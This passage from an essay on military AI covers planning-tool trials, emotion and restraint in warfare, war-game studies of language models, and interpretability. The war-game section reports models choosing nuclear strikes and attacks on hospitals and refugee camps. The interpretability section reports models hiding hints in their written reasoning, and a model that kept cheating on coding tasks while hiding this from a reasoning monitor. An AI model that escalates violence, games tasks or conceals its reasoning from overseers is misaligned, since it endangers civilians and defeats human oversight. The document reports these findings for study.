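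Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for developing a plan that units can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, errors were independent and nobody checked the work between steps, it would get all 13 right only about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). At 90% per step, the figure would be about 25%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a high score on one step does not justify automating the whole sequence.

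In May 2026, the Air Force began to link steps together in an experiment that chained three tools made by different teams. One sorted incoming information, another matched forces to the situation, and the last generated courses of action. A participating officer said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and finished five or six with the tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way, but early trends pointed to faster decisions. He gave no figure for the share of plans that would have worked.

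A later DASH experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew and measured the operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force wants to move successful tools onto classified networks, where they could use real performance data. *MA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for operational planning by language models. To test whether such tools can cope with the unexpected, the Air Force could hide the origin of each plan from the judges and have experienced officers play an enemy who tries to defeat it.

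## Emotion: fear, compassion and restraint

A plan can meet every standard a battle staff applies and still kill people whom some soldiers would have spared. Armies want commanders to control their fear and anger, but also rely on them to feel enough compassion to sometimes hold fire when the rules would let them shoot. People therefore cite machines' lack of emotion as both an advantage and a defect.

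### Feeling, reading and acting

"Emotion" can mean three things here. A commander may feel dread at the thought of burning the clinic. She may also predict that a frightened crew will drive the vehicle towards the crowded market, which requires her to represent their fear but not to feel afraid herself. And she may act as a compassionate person would, by waiting for one more pass of the drone.

People can recognise an emotion, or act in the way it usually prompts, without feeling it. An interrogator can read a prisoner's fear accurately without sharing it, and an exhausted nurse can be gentle out of habit. A machine might therefore do both without feeling anything. Whether any software has feelings is an open question, but most of the military arguments don't depend on the answer.

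Battlefield decisions clearly require an understanding of other people's emotions, because threats work through fear and armies collapse when morale does. Where restraint matters, they also require acting as a compassionate person would. Actually feeling compassion seems necessary only if nothing else reliably produces that behaviour, or if people are owed the feeling for its own sake.

### Arkin's case for machines without anger

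The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He didn't expect them to be perfect, but he thought they could behave better than real troops do under stress. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until somebody shoots at it before treating anyone as hostile. It doesn't take revenge when a comrade dies. Arkin also hoped it would avoid the kind of mistake made aboard the *Vincennes*, where frightened people interpreted what they saw to match what they expected.

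He relied on a survey by a U.S. Army mental health team for evidence of how real troops behave. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to report mistreating civilians.

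Arkin's argument depends on that last figure, but heavy combat and mental health problems showed a similar association. The three often occur together, so the survey can't isolate the effect of anger. It also doesn't show that machines would do better. Training people may also help. In a 2011 *Lancet* study by Christopher Warner and colleagues, about 14% of soldiers in one brigade in Iraq reported needless damage to property before a course in battlefield ethics, and 5% did afterwards, though the study had no control group.

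Some of the advantage comes from distance rather than from the absence of emotion. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone can also wait, because nobody is on board to be killed. An army with few drones may program them to protect themselves, which brings back a version of the problem.

A machine without anger also lacks any reluctance to carry out an atrocity. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between Vietnamese villagers and the American troops who were killing them, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Arkin's answer was to build the law into the machine with an "ethical governor" that allows a strike only if no rule forbids it and an order or rule of engagement requires it. The governor protects civilians only as long as the people who control its rules want it to.

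Arkin proposed a substitute for guilt. His software raises a number whenever a strike does more harm than predicted, and each time the number passes a set threshold, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons. The design reproduces one useful effect of guilt, greater caution after causing harm, without assuming that the robot feels guilt.

### People whom the law allows soldiers to kill

The law permits a great deal of killing, so obeying it would not settle the matter. Soldiers generally remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are captured, wounded or otherwise out of action. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected five accounts by soldiers who had a lawful target in view and did not want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a man running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, and held fire partly because of the trousers.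 Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu decided not to shoot and offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused.

Walzer accepts that the law allowed these men to fire. Opponents of emotionless weapons argue that the law permits soldiers to kill certain people but does not require it, and that human reluctance saves some of them. A weapon that attacks every lawful target would kill them all. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes the related argument that emotion is a check on rulers who order troops to fire on their own people.

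Wood and Rebera favour an Aristotelian view, in which a good officer feels and acts rightly and learns to be ashamed of disgraceful acts. They add that something that matters can stop people even when they weren't looking for it. They accept that anger can impair judgement, so they defend trained feelings rather than whatever a soldier happens to feel.

But this kind of compassion is unreliable. In another of Walzer's examples, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Compassion also favours people in plain view, and a gunner shelling a position ten miles away cannot see the people there. Sparing an enemy may also lead to other deaths, since the man Orwell spared may have gone on to kill one of Orwell's comrades.

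Nobody knows how many lives are saved by soldiers' reluctance to kill. Writers still cite the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in combat had fired their weapons as proof of a deep resistance to killing, but later historians found little evidence that he ever collected the figures.

### Damasio and the cost of feeling too little

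The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people cannot decide well without emotion. His patient "Elliot" had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible options, but he felt very little, and his working life and finances fell apart. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment, rather like Dennett's robot, which sorted through irrelevant effects while the bomb ticked.

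Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice with the bodily state that followed, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. When a similar option comes up, that state, or the brain's simulation of it, returns and steers the person away before careful reasoning begins, leaving fewer options to reason about.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with a card game in which players draw from four decks. The two bad decks pay $100 a card, but occasional penalties leave the player $250 down for every ten cards. The two good decks pay only $50 a card but leave the player $250 up for every ten. Healthy players moved to the good decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like Elliot's didn't sweat in anticipation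 and kept choosing the bad decks.

Later work weakened this evidence. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more carefully and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so unconscious bodily signals might not be needed to explain the result. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start, and patients with this damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble abandoning a first impression. Most researchers now accept that emotion and decision-making depend on overlapping parts of the brain, but the narrower claim that bodily signals guide good choices remains disputed.

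Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine may not need a body to learn which choices to avoid. A simple reinforcement-learning program would learn to avoid decks that lose $25 a card on average. But it would learn only about the outcomes that its reward measures. A person brings to a new situation feelings acquired in thousands of unrelated ones, including feelings about people in pain.

### A charge for every strike

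Developers could try to make a program reluctant by deducting points whenever it fires. Take the officer in the clinic case who considers a mistaken strike five times as bad as a successful one is good, so that *k* is 50 and a launcher is worth 10. Her break-even probability is 50/60, or about 83%. If the program must also pay 5 points for any strike, it fires only when

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 5 > 0,

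which means that *p* must be above about 92%. The charge captures something real about restraint, a demand for more certainty before killing.

But a valuable enough target outweighs it. If the launcher is worth 100 instead of 10, the same program fires at any probability above 37%. Lussu did not ask how important the Austrian officer was. A fixed prohibition would prevent this trade-off, but a crew that learned of the rule could protect its launcher by bathing next to it.

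The penalty is also the same whether the target is a man lighting a cigarette or a launcher about to fire on a town. Developers could raise it for people who are washing, sleeping or smoking, but the program might then learn to fire before looking closely enough to tell what they are doing. Developers could instead train the program on soldiers' choices, but they would have to decide whether it should copy Graves or his sergeant. Deducting points is also not the same as remorse, which many people consider part of answering for a death.

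### Language models in command of countries

Language models are different because they learned from text full of human fear, anger and mercy. Researchers have tested how this affects their behaviour by having them play leaders in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on 150 simulated games, ten for each of five models in each of three scenarios. In each game, a single model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with no human players, and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the scenario with no initial conflict, the average score was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Llama-2-Chat. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions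 of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained on human feedback, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. It ended one explanation with "We have it! Let's use it." It also followed instructions less well, so some of its choices may have been close to random. Still, the gap between it and the other models suggests that training can produce considerable restraint in a system whether or not it feels anything. Rivera and colleagues found that changing the general instructions made no significant difference, but they tested only a limited range and warn that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

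*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. After a de-escalatory first move, the chance of an aggressive second move was 65% for the experts, 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The uncertainty on these percentages is large, and the experts and GPT-4 may not have differed at all.

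The models represented temperament badly. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and found no significant difference in what the simulated teams did. Other details of the prompt mattered more. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Having a model write a longer discussion before choosing made its choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were.

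### Nuclear crises and the absence of fear

Newer models describe an opponent's state of mind much more fluently, but do not always act on their assessments. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, again without human players. Before each move, the models had to assess the opponent and predict its next action. In one game, Claude noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's apparent reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. Claude lost when GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike.

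At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a game feature that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

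Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

He suggests that the models may lack human fear. Fear of nuclear war weighed heavily on Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban crisis of 1962, whereas the models' outputs mostly treated nuclear strikes as tools. Arkin sees a machine's lack of fear as an advantage, because fear for their own lives makes soldiers fire too early. But a machine would also lack the fear of catastrophe that can make a leader stop. Fear can also push leaders to strike first, however, so its absence could make a strike more or less likely.

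The games don't establish that a lack of fear was the cause. Payne points out that leaders have faced few nuclear crises, so human restraint may be weaker than it looks. The models had also learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The game encouraged risk too. It always produced a winner, its briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again.

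GPT-5.2 also showed some restraint. One game ended in full nuclear war on a turn when it had chosen a smaller nuclear attack, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. Payne suspects that training on human feedback produced this restraint but cannot prove it from outside OpenAI.

### Strikes on civilians

Compassion would show most clearly in the treatment of civilians. To measure this, Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the set-up of Rivera and colleagues, with six countries and a list of 30 actions that included attacks on a hospital and a refugee camp. He ran 30 games each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of the Llama games, a third of the GPT-4o games and a sixth of the Gemini games. The average number of such attacks per game was 3.5 for Llama, 1.5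 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini.

All three models chose attacks on civilian targets far less often than random choice would have. Six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in a game. Five of the 30 listed actions were attacks on civilian targets, so random choice would have produced up to 42 of them. The law forbids such attacks outright, so the models' figures are still alarming, and the models are not reliable enough to be trusted with the decision.

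The harm grew as the games went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or power station, an expected number of deaths based on past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Something similar happens to people in long wars, but the study had no human players for comparison. The prompts varied only in the location of the conflict, which made little difference to attacks on civilian targets. Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence.

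### Newer models and deployed systems

Recent models appeared less prone to escalation in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for single recommendations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

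GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's games, so a change of model cannot explain the difference in its results. The number of turns explains part of it. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and if a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2's figure was 64%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from playing to win against an opponent that also escalates, from the deadlines, or from the different choices available.

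In the larger test, the models' answers also depended on the wording of the scenario and the country they were advising. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant rise. Averaged over all the models, that share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. They also asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions.

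It is hard to tell whether models have become more restrained since 2024, partly because the later studies used different tests. GPT-4 was less warlike than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' war games, but GPT-4o resembled human experts less closely than GPT-3.5 did. None of these later studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

Simulated play is also weak evidence about the systems that armies use. The studies tested general-purpose models, mostly with short prompts and fixed menus, whereas a military system has its own instructions, documents, tools and perhaps further training. Its output normally goes to an officer who may reject it. An army could test its own system in that setting and put the same questions to its officers, which Jensen and colleagues did not do. Even a comparison with humans would leave out the emotion in dispute. The 214 experts in the Taiwan game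 knew that nobody would die, so their choices cannot show how far real fear would have held them back.

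## Interpretability: what a commander can know about a machine's reasons

An officer who means to overrule a recommendation needs some idea of what it is based on. If a classifier labels a vehicle beside a clinic as a launcher with a score of 0.9, she will want to know whether the score came from launch tubes or from a shadow that looked like them. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why a system produced a particular output.

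### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the degree to which users or developers cannot tell how a system gets from input to output. Wood and Rebera, drawing on a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, point out that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. Three if-then rules written only in computer code are opaque to an officer who cannot read code. This kind of opacity comes from a lack of expertise, and a course or a colleague's explanation can remove it.

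Large networks are too big for even experts to understand by inspecting their weights. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would probably understand the network no better at the end. Developers may also retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a new version can replace it before reviewers have finished examining it.

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, can understand it. The clinic classifier's developers can print every weight, but training set the weights, and nobody decided what any of them should represent. A system that rewrites its own program during operation is also opaque, because nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. "In principle" seems too strong for the weights, since researchers have begun to work out what parts of trained networks represent.

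Burrell's list also included secrecy. A company may understand its product fairly well but refuse to share the details with the army that buys it, which is a contractual problem rather than a scientific one.

### Reasons, reliability and records

Knowing why a system does something is different from knowing that it works. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability (a system does what people expect) from understandability (it does so for reasons people can understand). *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) counts both as dimensions of transparency, along with explainability, interpretability and reliability, so an official who promises a "transparent" weapon might mean any of the five.

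A classifier is reliable if it is usually right in the conditions it was built for, and predictable if its users can tell what it will do in a given situation. One that always mistakes pipe lorries for launchers is unreliable on pipe lorries, but the error is predictable, so a careful crew can work around it. Traceability means having a record of what the system and its users did. A log may show that version 12 scored the image at 14:03 and that a named officer approved the strike at 14:07, but not why the score was 0.9. Interpretability doesn't guarantee any of these properties. For example, a rule that labels every vehicle with a long load a launcher is easy to understand but unreliable, because most such vehicles are not launchers.

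Holland Michel illustrates the limits of predictability with a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot predict its exact moves because they do not know the tunnels. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. In his view, operators need to know what the drone would do if it met a locked door or a sleeping child, whether or not they know that it will meet one.

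### Rules, weights and rewards compared

Expert systems are the easiest to interpret, because each answer comes with the chain of rules that led to it. They can also show which missing facts an answer depends on. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a French rule-based framework that helps law enforcement agencies process data lawfully and uses decision trees to determine which missing fact to request from the user. A similar program might prompt a commander to confirm that the clinic is still open.

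But a very large rule base can also be hard to understand. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year. An engineer could still trace the dozen or so rules behind one answer, but nobody could read all 6,200 and predict what the system would do with an unusual order.

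A neural network has no such chain to read, though some small learned models are simple enough to follow. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. This is good advice where the inputs are few and meaningful, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, but it is harder to apply when the input is several million pixels of drone footage.

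Reinforcement learning falls in between. People wrote the rewards, so anyone can see that hitting the clinic loses 100 points. In a small program, people can also read the estimates and find that "wait" is valued at 2.24 and "strike" at perhaps 1.9. But each estimate condenses thousands of simulated futures into one number, so people can't tell from it which futures made waiting look better. Larger programs store the estimates in a neural network and are opaque for the same reasons as any other neural network.

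### What explanation tools do

Researchers have built many tools to explain opaque systems from the outside. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. A counterfactual tool searches for the smallest change that would alter the answer. It might find, for example, that the score would fall below 0.5 without the tubes.

Explanation tools can expose a bad system. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Ten of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning trusted it at first. After the researchers showed them which parts of the pictures had driven its answers, mostly the snow, only three still trusted it.

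These heatmaps can also mislead. Wood retells an example from Rudin in which two heatmaps of the same photograph looked almost identical, although one marked the evidence that it showed a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it showed a flute. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned, yet some popular methods still produced much the same heatmaps. An officer looking at a bright patch over the launch tubes could not tell whether it reflected what the network had learned or merely the outlines in the picture.

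### Splitting up a score of 0.9

Shapley values put numbers on such explanations. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In AI, they divide the score among the features of the input in the same way.

Suppose the image has three features: launch tubes, a camouflage net and the clinic next door. The software hides some of them, for example by painting over the tubes, and records the classifier's score for every combination. These numbers are invented:

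| Visible features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Tubes | 0.40 |
| Net | 0.20 |
| Clinic | 0.10 |
| Tubes and net | 0.50 |
| Tubes and clinic | 0.70 |
| Net and clinic | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The contribution of a feature depends on what is already visible. Adding the clinic to an empty scene changes nothing, but adding it to the tubes raises the score by 0.30. The Shapley value *φ* of feature *i* is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could appear:

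*φ*(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*B* plus *i*) − *v*(*B*)].

Here *n* is the number of features, *v* is the score, and *B* is the set of features that come before *i* in a given order. Three features have six orders:

| Order | Tubes | Net | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes, net, clinic | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tubes, clinic, net | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Net, tubes, clinic | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Net, clinic, tubes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
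| Clinic, tubes, net | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Clinic, net, tubes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.15** | **0.20** |

The averages add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The commander learns that the tubes mattered most and the clinic mattered somewhat more than the net.

She cannot tell from the values whether the score is right, because they would still add up if the vehicle were a bread van. She also cannot tell why a clinic should make a launcher more likely. The enemy may hide launchers beside clinics, or the training photographs of launchers may all have come from one town with a lot of clinics. Only the first would be a sound reason, but the value is 0.20 in either case.

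The average can also mislead her about this image. In the table of scores, removing the clinic lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50. This drop is twice the Shapley value, from which she might have expected a score of 0.70. An officer who needs a probability of at least 83% to strike would do so at 0.90 and hold fire at 0.50, so the presence of the clinic would have led her to strike.

The scores also depend on how the software hides a feature. Painting over the tubes with canvas may give a different score from painting over them with sky, and somebody has to choose which to use. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features have more than a million, and practical tools have to rely on samples.

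### Looking inside language models

Other researchers study what happens inside a network. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that list as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of millions. They then look for the texts that activate each item. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found an item in a Claude model that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team increased the item's activity, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it tested whether the item had an effect.

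In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they substituted California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. Nobody has published a comparable account of how a model drafts a whole campaign plan.

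Language models also produce reasons in plain English, which is what most officers will read. The same 2025 work shows why these reasons may not be what caused the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one internal path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

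Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is not always a faithful record either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. Newer models may score differently. Similarly, if a staff officer's prompt reveals which plan the general prefers, a model might recommend that plan because of the general's preference but give only tactical reasons.

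Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a program that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that was given only its actions. When they penalised the model during training for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. An army that trains a model to give reassuring reasons could accidentally produce the same result.

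Even a poor explanation can sometimes reveal an error. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and then asked who the surgeon was to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother, and added that the riddle played on the assumption that surgeons are men. That explanation belongs to a famous riddle that resembles the question, so an attentive reader could see what had gone wrong.

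People also give false reasons for their choices. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair on the right, and none gave its position as a reason. So an officer's account of her own decision is not a reliable record of its causes, though her colleagues have usually had years to learn when to believe her.

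### Does lawful use require explanations?

People who demand explanations often start from the attacker's legal duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians. American policy, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. An argument from these duties might go as follows:

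1. A commander must judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
2. She cannot base that judgement on a machine's recommendation unless she knows the reasons for it.
3. An opaque system does not give her the reasons.
4. Therefore she cannot lawfully rely on an opaque system.

Several writers take a similar view. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) state it in their title, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), which is not about weapons, maintains that people who check compliance want the true reason for a decision, and advises extreme caution with techniques that cannot supply it. According to Wood, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon both treat explainability as relevant to weapons. The law is less definite, and UNIDIR's *Mystery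 Machines* objects that nobody has made clear what part understandability plays in legal compliance.

The second premise is too strong for identifying a target. Commanders have long relied on radar and informants without knowing how their reports are produced, and this can be reasonable if the reports have proved accurate. The premise is more convincing for proportionality. If software recommends a strike and estimates two civilian deaths, the commander has to know whether the estimate includes the people in a nearby clinic. But she could learn that from a list of what the estimate covers, without knowing how the network works internally.

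### Wood's reply: the dog and its handler

Wood thinks that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair a system. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Their users need to know when the missiles will work, and training can teach them this. Some opaque systems are used where a mistaken target is unlikely, such as in a dogfight between jets. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation. An explanation given beforehand would have to list every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the weapon might meet a target, or else leave most of them out.

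Where a person does supervise, Wood expects a short explanation to omit the subtle factors that decided the case and a full one to take too long to read in combat. He also fears that explanations will become a box to tick, so that armies hand systems to people who have barely trained with them. (How explanations affect people's tendency to over-rely on machines is a separate, experimental question.)

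Wood's alternative is the relationship between a combat dog and its handler. A handler who has trained with a dog for years knows when it will behave and when it may not, even without being able to read its mind. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this one less well. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and says that describing them to a stranger would not help much, because the stranger does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. In a later article, Wood and Rebera keep the idea of getting to know a system but are more cautious. They argue that, by default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, for instance when they would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well.

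In 2024 Wood expected most military AI to remain simple enough to be transparent. That part of his case is now weaker, because armed forces use large language models in planning and intelligence. His point about familiarity doesn't depend on that forecast, so it needs a separate test.

A handler's familiarity with a dog is a form of intuition, so it needs regular conditions and plenty of feedback. Dog handlers have both, since they see within minutes whether the dog found the explosives. Suppose an officer has watched a targeting system make 30 identifications, all of which later proved correct. A system that is wrong 9.5% of the time would produce such a run about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need 299 correct identifications in a row. Few officers will see that many strikes and learn the truth about each target. A dog also doesn't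 change abruptly, but if the developers retrain the system next month, much of her experience may no longer apply.

An enemy who adapts makes things worse. Researchers found KataGo's weakness at Go by training a program to attack it, not by becoming familiar with it or inspecting its weights. This suggests that armies should spend at least as much on hostile testing as on explanation tools. But in a statement published by UNIDIR, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If that is right, neither tests nor explanations can reveal them all in advance.

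*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as one of the main risks of AI weapons, and proposes that regulators define such weapons by their behaviour. This is closer to Wood's emphasis than to a demand for reasons. Wood seems right that tested performance can be enough for identification, provided the tests resemble the battlefield and somebody repeats them when the system or the enemy changes.

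### Answers that somebody can check

Tests of this kind need a right answer to compare with the output. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary in the U.S. Army War College's journal, argues that plans differ from identifications in this respect. If an operator is unsure whether a vehicle is a launcher, somebody can in principle go and look, and developers can retrain the classifier if it was wrong. Nobody can verify beforehand that a plan will work or that the enemy intends to retreat.

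The outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call questions with a right answer puzzles and questions without one mysteries. More data and computing power help with puzzles, but some uncertainty always remains in a mystery.

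For mysteries, Pfaff would ask whether people and machines together fit their environment, rather than whether the model is reliable. Staffs would repeatedly assess whether the system presents the relevant facts and whether its explanations are plausible and improve with feedback. He compares this to a predator needing to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison suits a long campaign with many small decisions, but much less a strike beside a clinic, because later successes do not make up for the people killed in a failed one. Pfaff reports no trial of the approach.

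The line between the two kinds of output is less sharp in practice. The identity of the vehicle is a puzzle, but if the drone cannot make another pass within ten minutes, the commander has to act without the answer. Plans contain many claims that a staff can check. The choice of infrared weapons for a cloudy day in the air force's 2025 trial was a wrong answer to a puzzle. A staff can also look up whether a bridge will bear a tank and whether there is enough fuel. Nobody can check the rest of the plan in time, but that is a smaller part, chiefly the enemy's reaction.

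A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they did not cause its recommendation. If the stated reason for a route is that the river is fordable in May, an engineer can measure the river, whether or not that fact influenced the model. Stated reasons are much weaker evidence about anything the staff cannot check, because the commander then has to rely on how the system reached its answer.

### The plan that is sound but baffling

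The hardest case for a commander is a plan that looks wrong to every experienced officer but is right. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect advanced AI to produce many such plans, and argue that the more creative a strategy is, the harder it will be to understand at first. They add that any explanation the system offers may be comforting but false. They cite no experiment for this, though the studies of written reasoning lend it some support. A commander can reject the plan and risk defeat by an enemy who trusts his own AI, or carry out a plan she does not understand. Hill and Blair cite a simulated Taiwan crisis, run for a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study, in which leaders slowed down to question the logic of AI recommendations.

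Their historical comparison is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant proposed to march his Union army deep into enemy territory, leave its supply lines behind and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman predicted defeat, because he thought Grant was putting himself in a position that an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring him into. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

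The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Sherman understood Grant's plan, objected to its risks and could argue with him about it. Sherman had also served with Grant for more than a year, and Grant would share the danger and answer for a failure. The story is also memorable because Grant succeeded. The Confederate general James Longstreet, like Sherman, trusted a commander with an excellent record, Robert E. Lee. On 3 July 1863, the day before Vicksburg surrendered, Longstreet carried out an attack for Lee at Gettysburg that he expected to fail, and it did, with terrible losses.

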